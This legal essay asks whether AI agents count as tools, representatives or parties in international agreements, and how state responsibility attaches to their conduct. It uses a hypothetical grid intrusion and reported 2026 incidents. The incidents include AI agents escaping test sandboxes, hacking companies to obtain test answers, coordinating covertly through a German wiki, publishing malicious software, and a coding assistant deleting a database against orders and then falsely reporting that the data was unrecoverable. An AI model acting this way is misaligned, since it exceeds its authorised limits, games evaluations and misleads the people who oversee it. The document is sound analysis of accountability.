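# When an AI system should count as a party rather than a tool in international agreements

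## What it means to be a tool, a representative or a party

International law has no special category for artificial intelligence. The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* notes that current law treats AI systems as objects. A state or company owns and runs them, as it would a ship or a radar, and when one does harm, lawyers look for the state, company or person responsible. Some scholars doubt that this will be enough once AI systems carry out long tasks with little supervision. They have discussed treating an AI system like an official with delegated authority, or even giving it obligations of its own.

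An invented case helps distinguish these roles. Two states, A and B, agree in writing that neither will run AI agents inside the other's power grid. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software or machines with little supervision. Later, A's cyber command, a branch of its armed forces, starts an AI agent with the single instruction to map B's networks. The agent gets into the control system of a substation in B and switches the substation off, which nobody at the command ordered.

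B complains that A's AI agent entered the grid in breach of an agreement. If the agent is a tool, its act is A's act. If it is a representative, it was acting for A under limited authority, and someone has to find out what the limits were. If it is a party, the promise binds the agent itself and the breach is its own. Choosing between these roles means answering three easily confused questions: whose act it was, who could bind whom, and who owes the obligation to stay out of the grid.

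The case is fairly realistic in 2026. In *How to Count AIs*, a law article on telling one AI system from another, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe AI agents that have planned and hosted live events and finished software tasks that take an expert nearly five hours. Newer models have since completed longer tasks. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) expect AI agents to play a growing role in military intelligence, planning, logistics and decision-making. AI agents have also done things their operators did not want. Arbel and colleagues cite a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite an explicit order to change nothing, then falsely reported that the data could not be recovered. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

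### The agreement and its parties

A and B have made a treaty. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how states make, keep and end treaties, defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever title the states give it. A treaty can consist of two diplomatic notes or a single signed document.

A party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. A state that has consented to a treaty not yet in force is only a "contracting state". If the AI agent had entered the grid after A consented but before the treaty was in force, A would not have broken the promise about power grids, though it would already have had a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

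Once in force, the treaty binds A and B, and they must perform it in good faith. It creates no obligations for a state C that never accepted it, so C's navy could run AI agents in B's grid without breaking this treaty, though it might break other rules. Private persons and companies are not parties either. *Treaty-Following AI* notes, for example, that a company can argue it has no direct duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the convention on trade in endangered species, only under the national laws that states pass to carry them out.

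The same is true, for now, of the AI agent. The treaty between A and B is about AI agents, but that does not make them parties to it, just as the convention on endangered species covers elephants without placing any obligations on them.

The Vienna Convention's definition of a party covers only states, but the Convention itself applies only to treaties between states. It leaves intact the legal force of agreements that states conclude with "other subjects of international law". International organisations, for instance, make treaties. The definition alone therefore does not prove that only states can be parties, and establishing what an entity would need in order to qualify would take further argument. No rule of international law currently counts an AI system among those other subjects.

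### Attribution and breach

To hold A responsible, B has to establish that the conduct is attributable to A, which means that it legally counts as A's act. B also has to establish that the conduct is a breach, which means that it does not match what one of A's international obligations requires. The standard statement of these requirements is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts, and states and courts widely accept the articles as a statement of customary law, the rules that grow out of states' general practice.

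Attribution is necessary because a state, though a legal person, cannot act by itself. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that an act of the state has to involve some action or omission by a human being or a group. The rules of attribution determine whose conduct counts as the state's. Broadly, this is the conduct of the organs of government and of those who act under their direction, instigation or control. The conduct of citizens and companies does not count merely because of their nationality.

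Either element can be present without the other. Suppose the cyber command's AI agent maps the network of B's fisheries ministry and never touches the grid. That is A's act, but it does not breach this treaty, though it may well break some other rule. Now suppose a teenager in A, with no link to the government, runs an AI agent inside B's grid. The treaty is meant to prevent exactly this kind of conduct, but the teenager's conduct is not A's act. A might still be responsible for its own failure to stop the teenager, if it had a duty to try. The Commission gives the example of a private crowd seizing an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the crowd's conduct as such, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the building.

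Whether B has to show damage depends on the content of the obligation. The Commission gives the example of a treaty that requires states to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact it is in breach, and nobody has to show a loss. The promise between A and B is not to run AI agents in the grid, so on a natural reading A is in breach as soon as its AI agent starts working there, before the substation goes off. The blackout affects what A has to repair.

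B also does not generally have to show that A acted intentionally. Some obligations, most obviously the ban on genocide, include a mental element. Where an obligation has none, only the act matters.

This distinction separates the excuses that A is likely to offer. A may say that it ordered only a map, which is an argument about attribution, if it is an argument at all. A may also say that it ran the AI agent on its own servers and the agent strayed, which is an argument about the meaning of "run inside", and therefore about breach. A could lose on one question and win on the other.

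### The three roles

Treating the AI agent as a tool requires the least new law. A's cyber command acts through it, as it would through a missile. A missile that hits the wrong building has no authority to exceed, so B only needs to ask who launched it. This view is harder to apply here because the people at A's cyber command only gave the agent a brief instruction, some time earlier, to do something else, and no human chose the substation.

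Rickli and Knappe hold that today's AI agents still pursue broad goals that humans set, and they describe such systems as "a technology through which humans exercise agency by delegating". But Arbel and colleagues argue, in effect, that the broad goal explains very little of what an agent does. An AI agent asked to organise a poetry reading, for example, settles the venue, the guest list and the calendar clashes, none of which the user has thought about. Arbel and colleagues say the "mere tools" view has "diminishing explanatory power" and that the simplest description is that the AI decided, whether or not it is conscious.

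Even if they are right that the AI agent in B's grid made a decision in that sense, this may not matter much for treaties. The capacity to decide makes the agent less like a missile and more like a soldier, but not like a state. A soldier on patrol makes dozens of decisions that no general hears about. Those decisions can still be acts of the soldier's state, yet the soldier is not a party to the state's treaties.

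A representative is a person or thing whose acts legally bind someone else, the principal. (Lawyers say "agent", which can be confused with "AI agent".) A representative's authority has limits. For example, a bidder at an auction may be allowed to spend no more than a thousand. On this view, the instruction to map B's networks limits what A's AI agent may do, and the AI agent exceeded that limit. The rules on attribution then determine whether the act still counts as A's.

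A representative can also make commitments, but switching off a substation commits A to nothing. Suppose B's engineers exchange messages with the AI agent while it is in their system, and it writes back that A will pay for the damage and cut its cyber forces by half. Does that message bind A?

The authority to make commitments for a state is separate from the state's responsibility for wrongful conduct. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can commit their state because of their office, while others usually need a document, known as full powers, that names them as the state's representative. If someone without authority concludes a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The International Law Commission wrote that these rules "have nothing to do with attribution" for the purposes of responsibility.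 A state is responsible for the conduct of its officials at any level, so a conscript can put it in breach of a treaty he had no authority to sign. An AI agent might likewise put a state in breach of its obligations without being able to make commitments for it.

A party is an entity that has consented to an agreement, has duties under it and must answer for failing to perform them. In the case so far, the AI agent cannot be a party, because only A and B promised anything. For it to become one, A, B and the AI agent would all have to accept a text in which the AI agent itself promises to keep out of the grid. Switching off the substation would then be the AI agent's own breach, and B could complain of it directly.

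When one side commits a material breach of a two-sided treaty, the Vienna Convention allows the other to suspend or end the treaty. This penalizes a state that was benefiting from the treaty. But it is hard to see what B could withhold from A's AI agent to back up its complaint, unless the agreement had given the agent something it needed for its goals.

A might also use the new party to avoid responsibility. *Treaty-Following AI* considers four ways of settling the legal position of a state's AI agents. States could write a special liability regime for them, grant them international legal personality (the capacity to hold rights and duties directly under international law), give them a status in national law and make them organs of the state, or leave them without any legal personality and attribute their actions to the state that deploys them. Only international personality would give the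 agents their own duties under international law, and the article rejects it as unnecessary and probably counterproductive because it would blur the deploying state's responsibility. It favours attribution without personality, which leaves states as the only ones that the treaty binds. The concern about blurred responsibility is a strong objection to making the AI agent a party instead of A, but a weaker objection to making it a party as well as A, since one actor's responsibility need not cancel another's.

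### Model, weights, instance and AI agent

All of this has treated "the AI agent" as one thing, like a person or a ship. It usually isn't.

A model is the trained system that takes in text or other data and produces an output. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and copying them copies the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a guide from a company that hosts AI models, describes a bare model as answering one prompt and then stopping, with no memory between calls. The model can produce a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry the request out. Engineers build an AI agent by surrounding the model with instructions, descriptions of the tools, a record of earlier steps and a loop that feeds each result back in.

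An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions, tools and memory. A's cyber command might start an instance from its copy of the weights a company trained, then connect the instance to network tools. Meanwhile, the company's other customers may be running instances of the same model for different purposes.

The line between an AI agent and ordinary automation is also blurry. Rickli and Knappe find no universally accepted definition of agentic AI. They treat agency as a matter of degree, with a system having more of it the more complex its environment and goal are, the more independently it acts and the more it can adapt. A timer that trips a breaker at midnight runs without supervision, but it would score close to zero on the other criteria. A and B would do well to define AI agents in their treaty, because A may otherwise argue that its program was only a script.

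Arbel and colleagues use an invented example to show how hard it can be to count AI actors. A household assistant, asked to speed up an internet connection, starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and delegates work to a cluster of small, cheap ones. Three months later it emerges that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The original and its copies might count as one actor, since they began as identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

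In this case, A's AI agent starts seventeen copies, of which sixteen draw maps and one reaches the substation. If they are tools, the number makes no difference, because A ran them all. If they are representatives, B will want to know what authority each had and whether the original could pass its authority on. If one of them is a party, it matters whether the copies count as the same party. The instance that accepted the agreement may have since shut down, and a copy with a fresh memory may have switched off the power, which leaves open whether the promise binds that copy. If the promise belongs to the weights, every instance has to keep it, but then a bank in B that uses the same model for its bookkeeping is running a party to a treaty about power grids.

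## When a state answers for what its AI system does

B can complain to A without settling how many AI actors entered its grid. It has to establish attribution and breach, the two elements in Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility. Articles 4 to 11 set out which conduct counts as a state's own, and B can work through them until it finds one that applies.

These articles refer to organs, persons, groups and entities but never mention software. The International Law Commission's commentary ties every act of a state to human conduct. Someone at A's cyber command started the AI agent, but nobody there chose the substation. Much of the legal dispute about AI and state responsibility is about whether the lack of a human choice matters.

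### Organs and bodies with governmental powers

Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ an act of that state, whatever the organ's function or rank. An organ includes "any person or entity which has that status" under the state's own law. Armed forces are the standard example. *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (Zigane, 2026) treats the hostilities that the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armies conduct with AI as directly attributable to those states. A's cyber command is a branch of A's armed forces, so Article 4 covers what it does with its AI agents.

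B is more likely to have trouble establishing the facts. Attackers can work through private groups or make an attack appear to come from another country, and B cannot rely on Article 4 until it has traced the AI agent to the cyber command. Haataja finds in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and Attribution in the Law of State Responsibility* that this problem affects cyber operations in general and that autonomy does not change the legal test.

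B can leave open whether the AI agent is itself an organ, because the cyber command already is one. The question would matter more if a government put a program in charge of an office where no official made the decisions. "Entity" is a broad word, and A could pass a law giving an AI system official status. A body without that status can also be an organ if it acts in complete dependence on the state, a test that the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied in its *Bosnian Genocide* judgment (2007). An AI agent on A's servers depends on A for its computing power and all its tools, so it is more dependent than any militia. But the Court had armed groups in mind, and B has no reason to extend the test to a program that an organ is already using.

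Article 5 covers persons and entities that are not state organs but have some governmental authority by law, such as a private firm that runs prisons, and only when they use that authority. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as the state's act while its ticket sales do not. If A's parliament had authorised a contractor to conduct cyber operations, and the contractor had started the AI agent, Article 5 would make the operation A's. The AI agent itself fits the article badly because Article 5 requires authority granted by law, and the agent's authority came from one sentence typed by an officer.

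### An AI agent that exceeds its instructions

A will probably reply that it ordered only a map. Under Article 7, however, the conduct of an organ, or of a body with governmental authority under Article 5, remains the state's act "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", provided that the organ or body was acting in its official capacity.

Haataja illustrates the rule with the *Caire* case of 1929. Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City. When that failed, they took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible even if the officers were acting against orders, because they wore uniforms and used army premises and so appeared to act for the state. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, likewise holds a state responsible when a member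 of its military cyber unit conducts unlawful operations against orders.

Article 7 matters most for AI agents because they typically fail by pursuing the principal's goal through means that the principal did not want and may have forbidden. If conduct that departed from instructions were not attributed to the state, it could avoid responsibility by giving a cautious instruction to a system whose behaviour it could not predict.

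It is less clear whose excess of authority Article 7 would cover here, because the officer who started A's AI agent stayed within his authority and only the agent went further. Haataja argues that if the official was acting with apparent state authority, the conduct is attributable to the state even when the program does something its programmers did not foresee. On that view, Article 7 isn't needed to attribute the conduct to A, since an organ used a tool and the tool went wrong. If the law instead treated the AI agent as part of the organ, Article 7 would apply to the agent directly, and A would still be responsible.

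The exception for private conduct is harder to apply. Haataja imagines an official who secretly alters Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, so that it also disrupts a competitor of the official's family business. No uniform or barracks would mark the attack as official, but Haataja thinks it would probably still look official if it came through servers known to belong to the state's cyber operations.

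The exception does not help A, because an AI agent has no family business and A's agent used A's servers throughout. The exception might apply if the agent had copied itself onto rented machines and kept running for its own purposes after the cyber command shut down the original. The copy would no longer be using anything of A's, so B would have to base its claim on A having started the process. The old cases about soldiers and customs officers give little guidance on that situation.

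### Actors outside the state

Article 8 attributes to a state the conduct of private actors, a "person or group of persons" who in fact act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The standard for control comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 decision in *Nicaragua*. The United States had trained, financed and supplied rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, but the Court held that this general support did not make the rebels' violations American acts, because the rebels could have committed them without American control. The United States would have needed "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations took place.

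The Court kept this test in *Bosnian Genocide* when it decided whether Serbia was responsible for the killings by Bosnian Serb forces at Srebrenica. It required proof that the state had effective control over, or gave instructions for, each operation in which violations occurred. Instructions about the group's overall activity were not enough. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used a looser test in *Tadić* (1999), which required only "overall control". A state has overall control when it helps to organise, coordinate or plan a group's military actions.

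Zigane prefers the overall control test when a state backs an armed group that uses AI weapons, because opaque algorithms and weaker human control make it extremely difficult to prove that the state directed a violation. Overall control is easier to prove, but AI probably makes little difference to the choice of test, because the test concerns the link between the state and the group. A message from the state ordering the group to attack a town is equally good evidence if the group then attacks with autonomous drones. In any case, a claimant before the International Court of Justice has to meet that Court's test of effective control, which some states also accept for cyber operations. Brazil's 2021 position, published by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia, calls for proof of effective control.

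An AI agent does not fit the wording of Article 8 well, because the article is limited to persons and groups of persons, whereas Article 4 at least mentions entities. If the wording is set aside, the test of instructions is the easiest for B to meet, because A's cyber command did give an instruction. Control is harder to show. The *Tallinn Manual* describes it as the ability both to cause the activities that make up an operation and to stop them. The cyber command may have been able to stop its AI agent, but nobody was watching the operation as it happened, and the more freely a system works, the less any state can be said to control a specific act.

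Article 7 does not extend to Article 8, which is the main reason the choice between the articles matters. A soldier belongs to the state whether or not he follows orders, but a hired hacker is connected to it only by its orders or control, so when he acts outside them there may be no basis for attributing his conduct to the state. The Commission allowed for some deviation, treating conduct as the state's if it was "really incidental to the mission" and not clearly beyond it. The *Tallinn Manual* gives the example of a company that attacks one state's industrial control systems on another state's behalf. If the malware spreads and causes damage in a third state, that damage is attributable to the state the company was acting for. If the company takes malware made for use against one state and uses it to attack another, the second attack is not attributable.

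Suppose, then, that A's AI agent were an Article 8 actor. Entering the substation's control system was incidental to mapping B's networks, but switching the substation off added nothing to the map, so A could argue that the shutdown clearly went beyond the mission. The entry itself would still be a breach, and B could claim the blackout as damage that resulted from it. But B would have to argue for a result that would have followed automatically under Articles 4 and 7.

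Under Article 11, a state answers for conduct that was not otherwise its own if it acknowledges and adopts that conduct. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that Iran had made the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran its own act when its leaders approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. The article requires more than a statement of support. A minister in A who called the blackout "well deserved" would not have adopted it, but A probably would have if it had kept the AI agent in the substation and used the access to bargain with B. Article 11 refers only to "conduct" and does not mention persons or entities, so its wording fits an AI agent better than that of any other article.

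### Whether a human being has to act

Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, treats the Commission's remark about human beings as a strict condition, so a state cannot be responsible for harm that does not originate in a person's act or omission. Boutin also argues that the human conduct must have caused or contributed to the breach, and looks for such conduct in four situations.

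If a soldier uses an object-recognition system while also looking at the object, the soldier's conduct is enough to attribute the act to the state. An air defence system in automatic mode gives its operator only a few seconds and little information, so Boutin relies instead on the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits. Boutin also relies on them when an operator formally approves a system's recommended targets but can't really check them. A future AI system might behave beyond human control, and its link to any human conduct may be "too vague and weak". Boutin suggests that it could still count as acting under the state's direction or control under Article 8, and that Article 7 might cover its excesses. But this would mean treating the machine as an independent agent, which Boutin considers highly debatable, preferring to keep the focus on humans.

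A's AI agent is closest to the air defence system. People at the cyber command chose to release it into B's networks, gave it tools and set what limits it had. Boutin would attribute the result to A because of those choices.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, reaches the same result but thinks Boutin's reasoning is mistaken. If a decision to deploy is a sufficient cause when an air defence system fires by itself, it is hard to see why it stops being one when the system is more advanced. Gaeta's deeper objection is that attribution does not depend on causation at all. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Commission's rules, described attribution as a legal operation that has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality", and the Commission followed him. Attribution depends instead on whether people whose conduct counts as the state's were performing one of its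 functions when they deployed the system. Gaeta calls attribution "unquestionable" in that case, and warns that any other answer would let states avoid responsibility by using software that nobody can explain.

Boutin's suggestion for the most independent systems depends on Article 7 covering Article 8 actors, and Gaeta is also right that it does not. As a result, the theory that gives an AI system the most independence would protect its victims least when the system disobeys.

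Gaeta's argument is about weapons, though, so it applies less neatly to A and B. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon has launched an attack, and a strike on the wrong target is still part of that attack, whereas A's officer launched a survey. The point about state functions still works, since mapping another state's networks is government business, and B should win. But the argument doesn't settle how long a deployment lasts. If the AI agent starts copies, the copies hire other AI agents and one of those does the damage a month later, someone will have to decide whether this is still the conduct that the officer began.

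Haataja treats all such software as a tool and gives two examples. Stuxnet did what its makers had planned. Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had to protect its own software and attack its rivals' without human help, and its strategic choices often surprised its developers. Haataja argues that people had still set Mayhem's goal and that its behaviour was ultimately the product of its code, so its autonomy changed its connection to human control but did not end it.

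That description suits Mayhem better than it suits an AI agent built on a language model, because the model's rules come from training rather than from a programmer, and developers discover many of them afterwards. Haataja's conclusion can still hold without this premise. If attribution depends on who used the system and in what capacity, the user need not have been able to predict the outcome.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, also finds existing law sufficient, because a commander who fields a weapon is an organ of the state. But Pacholska proposes that weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation be treated as "state agents", the legal term for those through whom a state acts, and that their conduct be attributed to the state as that of organs is. The proposal borrows from a 1949 opinion in which the International Court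 of Justice described an agent of the United Nations as any person through whom the organisation acts. Pacholska sees no reason why this definition could not extend to objects, but acknowledges that this would be new law.

One reason for the proposal is that B would not need to find the commander. If one AI system started another, and B could show only that both were A's, that would be enough under the proposal. A weaker reason is fairness. Pacholska argues that if the state answers only through a commander's wrongful act, the commander may face a military court for a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen. This is not very convincing, because state responsibility does not need a guilty individual, as Pacholska's own article explains. A state can answer for its commander's act without punishing the commander.

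In a passage quoted in Rohit Gupta's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Jaemin Lee, another scholar of international law, thinks state responsibility cannot be settled until there is a "final conclusion" about the nature of AI. Lee argues that if systems escape human control to the point of needing legal personality, it becomes problematic to blame a creator or owner who neither knew of their actions nor controlled them. Lee also suggests that a state could delegate authority to an AI system, which would then count as one of the state's organs or entities.

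Gupta replies that the Articles use "organ" and "entity" to identify the human beings behind the conduct, so AI systems cannot be either under present law. In Gupta's view, Lee, Pacholska and Haataja need a basis outside the Articles for reading the terms to include AI systems, and it is not enough that this reading would be useful and that nothing forbids it. A state is responsible for what today's systems do through the people who deploy them. For a system that really had gone rogue, Gupta would rely on a state's duty of due diligence to prevent harm to others from its territory.

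Gupta goes too far in claiming that Boutin absolves the state in the last of the four situations, because Boutin offers Article 8 there. But the answer to Lee is sound. A state is responsible for an army unit even if its government neither knew of nor controlled what the unit did, so the lack of knowledge and control cannot be what makes AI special. The nature of the AI system would matter if states chose to make it a separate legal person, since the conduct of private persons is not normally attributed to the state. Even then, A could not disown its AI agent just by registering it as a person. The Commission wrote that a state cannot avoid responsibility for a body that really acts as its organ by denying it that status in domestic law. Haataja considers software with a degree of legal personality and finds that its link to the people who created it is enough for attribution.

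Pacholska and Gupta both wrote that fully autonomous systems did not exist. Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones* discusses a June 2026 *New Scientist* report that Ukrainian forces had used fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers in a one-off test in mid-2024. The report does not necessarily contradict them. A drone that finds and attacks soldiers without help is autonomous in the ordinary sense, but Pacholska means a weapon that can change its own rules beyond the framework it was given. Under either definition, Ukraine's armed forces would have been the ones using the drones.

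### Why breach is often harder to prove

If B has established attribution, proving a breach is fairly easy, because its treaty with A doesn't depend on what either state knew or intended. It would be harder if the two states had agreed not to "knowingly" enter each other's grids, or not to damage them "intentionally". Nobody at the cyber command knew that the AI agent was in the substation. The agent may have had a full description of the place in its working memory, but it is unclear whether this would count as A's knowledge. If the agent is a tool, its records are no more A's knowledge than the contents of an unread file. If the law treated it like a state organ, B could argue that A knew whatever the agent had registered. So the legal status of AI agents may matter more for breach than for attribution. Pacholska leaves open what it would mean to apply the rules for organs to machines.

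Much can depend on this under the laws of war. Pacholska gives the example of an army base that uses an AI defence system to identify approaching threats. Villagers fleeing an armed group come towards the base in the dark, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to warnings. In one version, human sentries wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile and the commander gives the order to fire. In the other, the system fires by itself.

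Attribution is straightforward in both versions. But Pacholska argues that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the principle of distinction, the rule against attacking civilians. On this view, if the commander took every feasible precaution in the first version, there was no breach, and the state owes no reparation for a wrongful act. In the second version, there was a breach because nobody made the checks that were possible.

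Some legal authority supports the view that the rule against attacking civilians covers only intentional attacks. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which decided on state responsibility after the two countries' war, accepted in 2005 that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but did not find evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians. A British court described the principle in 2017 as a ban on intentional attacks. Pacholska finds the same view in official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States, but admits that the support is modest. Gaeta disagrees, and holds that an attack on civilians is a violation even if it results from an honest mistake. If Pacholska is right, an AI system that misidentifies targets could make unlawful killings harder to establish, since its users can sincerely say that they believed it. Responsibility would then depend mostly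 on the duty to verify targets.

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raises these questions. It killed about 120 children during the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. Boutin's article, written before the war, describes an earlier stage of the project, in which AI processed drone footage for military analysts. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026), press reports citing US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and nobody has publicly established what the AI contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

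Armed forces are organs of their state, so for purposes of attribution their strike is the state's act whether an analyst, an old database or a language model put the school on the list. The dispute would be about whether the strike breached international law. If the American position is that only intentional attacks on civilians violate the principle of distinction, a mistake about the building is a defence under that rule. It is a much weaker defence against a claim that the state failed in its duty to do everything feasible to check the target, especially if someone had warned that the information was wrong. Pacholska points to the 2015 American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, where a failure to take precautions led to findings that both rules had been broken. Zigane adds that such rules protect the international community as a whole, so states other than the injured one can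 also invoke responsibility for violations.

At this stage, officials who relied on a system they had good reason to trust would be in a better position than officials who relied on one they had never tested. Pacholska notes that lawyers have not settled whether bad intelligence from an AI system is a mistake of fact or a technical error. The evidence is also unlikely to be public, because armies rarely disclose how they chose a target.

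A state can also commit a breach before it uses an AI system. Boutin points to the duty to review new weapons in Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and to the duty to ensure respect for the laws of war. A state that bought a targeting system and deliberately avoided finding out whether it could distinguish a school from a barracks could be responsible even if the system never fired. The same reasoning does not help B much in peacetime unless the treaty on power grids includes a duty to test AI agents before releasing them, which B might want to ask for.

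State A could also plead force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to comply. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but distinguish it from a design fault. Gaeta doubts that AI errors could easily meet the conditions. The defence would be particularly weak for State A, because a state cannot rely on force majeure if it assumed the risk of the event, and State A released a system that it knew might stray.

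### What states have said about autonomous weapons

States have discussed machines that choose targets mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons. In 2019, its group of government experts agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The experts could not agree on a definition of weapons that choose targets. In their 2022 report, which Pacholska quotes, they repeated that "every internationally wrongful act of a state" entails that state's responsibility, including acts that involve these weapons.

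The same idea appears outside Geneva. Gupta cites the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on military AI, which affirms that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". These texts create no new rules of attribution, and their passages on human accountability concern people at least as much as states. But they make it difficult for a state that endorsed them to argue that an autonomous weapon, rather than the state, committed a violation. They would also be an obstacle to any agreement that made a military AI system answerable instead of its state.

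It is less clear that they cover A's AI agent. The agent was sent to map a network, so it was not obviously a weapon, and it became destructive only when it reached the substation. B could still rely on the Articles, which apply to any kind of state conduct.

Governments agree much less about how much control people must have over these weapons. Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, a chapter in the same book as Haataja's, reports that Germany and Greece read the laws of war as requiring some human control over the choice of targets. Britain argued that control comes from safeguards over a weapon's whole life and that direct human involvement in every action may not be practical. A senior US defence lawyer said in 2019 that human control should not be "an end in itself". Jensen agrees with the American view and would judge a weapon by whether it follows the law,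 whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

That disagreement affects what would count as a breach but hardly affects attribution, because even the governments most permissive about autonomy accept that they answer for their own weapons. In November 2026 the Convention's review conference in Geneva extended the expert talks but gave them no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The guiding principles therefore remain political commitments, and a state that wants a binding limit on another's AI agents has to negotiate it separately, as A and B did.

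## When the AI system belongs to a private company

Suppose A's cyber command had nothing to do with the substation. A company in A was testing a new model, and its AI agent escaped onto the internet, entered B's grid and switched off the power. B's treaty claim fails on attribution, because private conduct counts as a state's act only if the state directs, controls or later adopts it. A may license the company, tax it and buy its products, but none of that amounts to control over what the AI agent did.

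Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train, test and run most of the strongest AI systems. But attribution depends on who operates a system, not who built it. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times, using several companies' models. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. All 19 are attributable to Britain because the institute is part of the British government. Mythos 5 also attacked real systems in a similar failure during one of Anthropic's own exercises, but that was private conduct.

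### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. The models got out and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that AI agents that were supposed to work alone in separate test runs left each other messages and divided up the work. Their recorded reasoning includes doubts about whether the intrusion into Hugging Face was authorised. OpenAI says the incident shows that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Hugging Face had caught the intruder by itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous AI agent system on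 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which the company published on 30 July, describes three cases in which its Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. In September, the company disclosed a fourth case, from January. Each time, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

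Anthropic's view of these cases changed within six weeks. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that the targets were part of the exercise. In September it judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real. It also regretted relying on what Claude said it believed. This suggests that a legal rule that depends on what an AI agent knew could be hard to apply, since the developer had the full transcripts and still revised its answer.

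Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. According to the statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a contractor's error had given a model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target in Google's exercise shared its name with a real company, and that the model stopped once it identified the mistake. In Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google says that the incidents caused no damage and that it does not consider them misalignment. The same contractor, Irregular, ran the exercises for Anthropic, Meta and Google.

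International law has little bearing on the Hugging Face case because, as Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, both the victim and OpenAI are American companies. Any claim would go to American courts, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not plan to sue for the time being.

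Another OpenAI incident did cross a border. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, OpenAI's AI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki for programmers over three months. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents used the wiki as a message board and that OpenAI kept quiet about this for weeks. Germany could take up its citizens' complaint against the United States only if the United States had itself done something wrongful.

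### When the victim is a foreign government

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government health website in June. The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reports that the agent accessed public and non-public data. Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* describes the data as health care records and the case as apparently the first of its kind.

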